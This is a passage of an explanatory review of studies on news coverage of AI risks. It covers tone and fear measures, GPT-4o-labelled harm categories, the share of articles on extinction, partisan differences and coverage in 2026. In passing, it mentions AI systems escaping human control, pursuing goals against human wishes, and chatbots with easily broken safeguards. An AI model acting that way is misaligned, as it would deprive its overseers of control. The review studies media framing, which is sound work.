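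The letter was partly a response to ChatGPT and its successors, so the launch may have changed the news indirectly. Monthly figures would help separate the effects of the launch and the letter. The letter could not explain danger frames becoming more common as early as December 2022, and the launch alone would be a poor explanation for a jump that came only in late March.

Paluch (2026) tested a shorter period in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis covering 14,752 articles from 14 US outlets. Paluch registered the hypotheses and methods before running the main analysis, and found no significant change in the trend in tone between the 30 days before ChatGPT's release and the 30 days after it. This period does not include the open letter.

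But the test was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The plausible range for the change in trend ran from −0.043 to +0.014 standard deviations a day (a standard deviation measures how much articles typically differ from the average). After 30 days, the tone could be anywhere from 1.3 standard deviations lower to 0.4 higher than if the old trend had continued. Paluch also searched only for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so he missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT or chatbots.

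Another of Paluch's results shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. Of the three OpenAI releases he tested, only GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, preceded a significant decline in tone. He dates its release to 28 May 2020, three days after George Floyd's death. The protests that followed are a much more likely explanation than a language model few newspaper readers had heard of, especially since *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* links Floyd's death to more negative AI coverage.

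### The longer run, to 2025

Paluch found that tone declined by 0.031 standard deviations a year from 2018 to 2024, or about 0.2 in total. This small decline occurred in left-wing, right-wing and centrist outlets. Meanwhile, language about the future became slightly more positive, mainly in centrist outlets. An article can combine criticism of how companies use AI now with high hopes for its future, and a single tone score will hide the difference.

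*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (Jain and Ranganathan, 2025) analysed 22,230 articles published by ten technology sites between 2006 and July 2024. Positive sentiment was generally stronger than negative, but both increased after 2022 as neutral language declined. Neither increase alone shows whether coverage became more or less favourable to AI.

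Their monthly results swing widely. In April 2024 the software rated the average article 67% positive, and by July negative sentiment made up more than half. The software was trained on tweets, so it may not rate long articles accurately. It also rated *Gizmodo* more negative than positive, whereas Nguyen and Hekman's software had scored it the most positive of their four outlets. *Gizmodo*'s coverage of AI may have become more negative after 2021, or the two programs may score the same text differently.

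More recent headlines look calmer. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyzes 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and classes 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative, which leaves about 77% neutral. Its summary describes the tone as neutral to positive, which fits 95% of the headlines. Because most are neutral, "neutral to negative" would also fit 82%.

In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion. They analyzed nearly 70,000 headlines and argue that news outlets systematically use alarmist language and make people more afraid of AI than its documented abilities justify. Software designed to detect fear will find it in some headlines that other software classifies as neutral, such as a plain report that a scientist has warned about AI.

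## Which AI risks does the news report, and how often is human extinction among them?

A score for tone or fear doesn't show whether a frightening headline is about job losses, faked videos or human extinction, so researchers have to define each risk and count it separately. The most detailed counts come from two 2025 papers by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, both using English-language online news from January 2022 to October 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers outlets in 27 countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares coverage in six of those countries, and also compares US outlets with different political leanings.

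The six-country corpus is almost certainly part of the 27-country corpus, because it has 31,252 articles, exactly the number those six countries supplied to the larger one. The second paper therefore doesn't independently confirm the first. But the researchers sorted the harms into different categories each time, so comparing the two papers can show how much the categories affect the result.

### How a language model labelled the harms

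For the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for 41 terms such as "ChatGPT", "facial recognition" and "weapons system". This returned 1.2 million links. They kept only those to national outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, which left 163,314. Their program could download only 42,853 of these articles (26%), mostly because the rest were behind a paywall or a registration page or had disappeared. Newspapers that charge their readers are therefore underrepresented.

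The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, for most of the reading. It first identified 32,439 articles that described any effect of AI, good or bad. It then wrote a one-sentence summary of every actual or possible harm in those articles, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Finally, it assigned each summary to one of about 30 narrow categories, which the researchers grouped into 12 broad ones.

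To check the last step, two of the researchers labelled 1,060 summaries themselves. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.97 after correction for chance), but GPT-4o chose the same broad category as they did only 64% of the time. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was a weak 0.60. The researchers found many of the mismatched labels plausible, but judged the label plainly wrong for about 15% of all the summaries. They reported results only for the six broad categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the true cases.

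The classifier did much better than average on existential risk. It found 36 of the 38 summaries that the researchers had put in that category (a recall of 0.95), and three quarters of its existential labels were right. If these error rates held for the whole corpus, the true number of existential harms would be about a fifth lower than its count, but 38 examples are too few for a precise correction.

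GPT-4o was worst at recognising summaries that described no harm. It recognised about five of the 97 that the researchers identified, so some of the 16,312 articles that supposedly report a harm probably don't.

The researchers' published instructions also mistakenly repeat the definition of ethical problems, about unequal access to AI, as the definition of "existential threats". GPT-4o could hardly have found 95% of the true cases by following that definition, so either it relied on the category's name or the researchers gave it different instructions from the ones they published.

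### How often existential risk appears

The table shows each category as a share of the articles that report a harm, as the researchers present it, and then as a share of all the AI articles they collected. An article can report several harms, so the categories overlap.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles that report a harm | Approximate number of articles | Share of all AI articles collected |
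|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election interference | 50.6% | 8,250 | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% | 5,370 | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loss of human creativity | 14.2% | 2,320 | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech | 8.29% | 1,350 | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, collapse of civilisation | 7.24% | 1,180 | 2.8% |
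| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.86% | 300 | 0.7% |

Existential risk appeared in about one in 14 articles that reported a harm, or one in 36 of all the articles collected. The second figure may be slightly too low, because the search terms also included "virtual reality" and "driverless car", and some of those articles may have little to do with AI. Existential risk appeared in about one in 28 (3.6%) of the 32,439 articles in which GPT-4o found any effect of AI.

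All these figures overstate the share that is about extinction alone. The formal definition covers extinction and the collapse of civilisation, but the researchers' examples also include AI systems that escape human control and cause wars or cyber conflicts. But they classify chatbots that explain how to build biological weapons as a content safety issue, even though some people think such weapons could cause extinction.

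The share varied moderately by region. It was 9.0% of articles reporting a harm in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the news focuses more on harms people already experience than on warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They were more puzzled by how rarely the articles mentioned AI's harm to the environment.

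### The same articles in different categories

The researchers in the six-country study used the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. GPT-4o did far better with these categories, reaching an average F1 of 0.90 on 300 summaries that the researchers had labelled by hand. Seven broad categories are easier to tell apart than 30 narrow ones, but they group very different risks together. For example, "AI system safety, failures and limitations" covers both AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and software that makes mistakes or can't explain its decisions.

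In the six-country study, the "AI safety" category, which includes human extinction, appeared in 20% of the US articles that reported a harm. The study gives no separate figure for extinction. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 6.7% of the North American articles that reported a harm. About nine in ten of the articles collected from North America were American, so both figures mostly describe US coverage, but the "AI safety" figure is three times as large. Treating "AI safety" as a synonym for extinction would therefore greatly exaggerate how often the news mentions extinction.

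Environmental harm also barely shows up in the results. In the 27-country study, it had its own category, which ranked last. In the six-country study, it falls under "socioeconomic and environmental harms", the largest category in the United States at 37.4%. Most of that share probably comes from articles about jobs and the economy, so it doesn't show that American journalists often write about AI's environmental harm.

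The most common risks differed among the six countries. In Britain, India, Australia and Israel, more articles mentioned malicious uses, such as fraud and disinformation, than socioeconomic and environmental harms. The reverse was true in the United States and South Africa. South Africa had the highest share for socioeconomic and environmental harms (44.7%) and Israel the lowest (25.2%). The share for discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel. Only the differences in privacy and security were small enough to be due to chance.

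Allaham and colleagues suggest that national history, such as the legacy of apartheid in South Africa, may explain some of this. But only 206 articles in the South African sample report a harm, and 148 of them come from one website, *Daily Maverick*. The *Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of Israel's 266. With so few outlets, a difference between countries may reflect a difference between newsrooms. The statistical tests can't separate the two because they treat every article as independent evidence about its country.

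### Do left-leaning and right-leaning outlets report different risks?

The British study of 2018 had already found that right-leaning and left-leaning outlets chose different AI topics. In the United States from 2022 to 2024, they also reported different risks:

| Category | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
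| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

When right-leaning outlets covered discrimination by AI, they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They reported, for example, that ChatGPT favoured left-wing views and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that treated applicants of colour unfairly, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, Hansen (2026) uses the term "red-techno scares" for Fox News's discussion of AI risks since ChatGPT's release.

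Right- and left-leaning outlets also focused on different system failures. Right-leaning outlets focused on AI with dangerous abilities that could wipe out humanity or escape its control, while left-leaning outlets focused on unreliability, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. This fits the 27-country study, in which existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles. Environmental risk was more common in left-leaning outlets, appearing in 2.4% of their articles, compared with 0.7% in right-leaning outlets.

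These examples show that outlets can put very different stories into one category, but the researchers didn't measure how common each kind of story was. Some of the phrases they quote as politicised language seem to come from GPT-4o's summaries, so the wording may not be the journalists' own.

The categories also affect comparisons by political leaning. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets in North America wrote about "societal" risks more often than any other group (58.8% of their articles). In the six-country study, right-leaning US outlets wrote about "socioeconomic" harms less than any other group. The results probably differ because "societal" includes deception and political manipulation, which fall mainly under malicious use in the MIT categories.

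The "right-leaning" category is also narrow. The US group has only about 460 articles, and more than half come from two websites, Hot Air and NewsBusters. NewsBusters exists to criticise what it sees as liberal bias in the media, so it is not surprising that its AI articles often concern bias against conservatives. Fox Business is in the separate "right-center" group. Other regions have even fewer right-leaning articles. Existential risk appeared in 23.1% of those in Oceania, the highest share for any region and political group, and societal risks appeared in 61.5%, but both figures could come from a sample of just 13 articles, three of them about existential risk.

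### Too much about extinction, or too little?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches how the media cover technology, thinks journalists have given far too much space to extinction. According to Nielsen, she argues that claims about a future catastrophe distract from current problems, including discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. Her Freethink essay describes the media in 2023 as flooded with doomsday scenarios and cites a *Time* cover that June about the end of humanity.

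The counts don't support her complaint as a description of the whole period. Discrimination alone appeared in about 2,120 articles, which is 13.0% of those that reported a harm and nearly twice as many as mentioned existential risk. Her complaint fits the environment better, since existential risk appeared in almost four times as many articles as environmental harm, but this doesn't show that one subject displaced the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi concluded in a 2025 study that stories about existential risk do not distract from AI's immediate harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) announced their findings.

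An average over 34 months can also hide a short rise in alarm. The previous studies found that language about danger became more common after ChatGPT's release, and Weiss-Blatt is writing mainly about 2023. If, for example, half of the 1,180 articles that mentioned existential risk had appeared in two months of that year, and those months had supplied a tenth of all the articles that reported a harm, existential risk would have appeared in 36% of such articles in those months and 4% in the others. Allaham and colleagues give no monthly figures, so their results can't rule this out.

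Article counts also don't measure prominence, since a *Time* cover story and a short item at the bottom of a website each count as one article. Weiss-Blatt reports that a *Guardian* piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion piece on best-case scenarios, and that a *Financial Times* essay about "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story on the day it appeared. If articles about existential risk made up 2.8% of AI news but each had five times the usual number of readers, they would account for about 13% of what people read about AI.

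She also argues that journalists who quote warnings of catastrophe rarely explain who funds the organisations behind them, or mention their links to rationalism, a movement that aims to improve reasoning, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Neither study tests this. Researchers would have to check whether articles identify the funding and affiliations of the people they quote, including those who dismiss the risk, many of whom also have financial interests.

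Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI, makes nearly the opposite complaint. In Transformer's *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously*, he writes that most journalists scoff at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything humans can, and treat it as a marketing stunt. He compares this to the press's failure, for decades, to take the scientific consensus on climate change seriously. He argues that if companies build AGI soon, they will be making decisions for all of humanity with little public debate. *The Case for Journalism on AI* quotes his estimate that only about 20 journalists in the world cover AI full-time.

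The low share of articles about existential risk gives this complaint some support. The 1,180 articles came from no more than 157 news sites, an average of at least seven or eight per site in almost three years. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they had links to, so the real average may have been closer to one a month per site. News sites did cover the subject, but a reader of only one of them could easily have missed it.

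But a count of mentions can't show whether journalists take the possibility seriously, which is Hashim's main concern. GPT-4o's labels, like the earlier ones for danger language, don't distinguish articles that endorse a warning from those that mock it. An article could also discuss AGI at length, including its effects on jobs and political power, without being counted in the existential category.

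Whether 2.8% is too low or too high also depends on how likely extinction is, which no count of articles can settle.

### News since October 2024

Measurements of how often the news mentions extinction stop at October 2024. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and identified whether to slow down AI development as one of three main debates. Their data also end in 2024.

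*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers English-language news up to December 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify risks in about 390,000 of 2.3 million AI articles, or 17%. The share in the 27-country study was 38%, but the two projects selected articles and defined risks differently, so the gap doesn't show a decline. Because Zhang and colleagues were building a database of incidents, they sorted only reports of specific events into types and set aside general discussion. The most common type of incident was a system that failed to work reliably (about 20%). In a hand-labelled sample of 2,000 AI reports, 193 described an incident and 407 discussed risks more generally. Warnings about extinction nearly always belong to the second group, because the event hasn't happened, so the database can't show how often journalists wrote about extinction.

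Other studies of recent news focus on tone or on which companies get covered. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found that 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies were positive. The media-monitoring firm CARMA examined 12,000 articles from 2025 and reported in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) that OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%.

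Impressions of how much people talk about extinction changed quickly in 2026. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced a podcast by remarking that people had moved on from the subject. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post on X had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working to keep AI under human control, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Axios reported that an esoteric debate had become an urgent question for politicians, investors and millions of other people.

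Researchers counting this coverage must decide what belongs in the existential category. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Researchers must also separate reports of a warning from attacks on it. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story with a headline about "out-of-control" AI fears, and The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* followed with a critical commentary.
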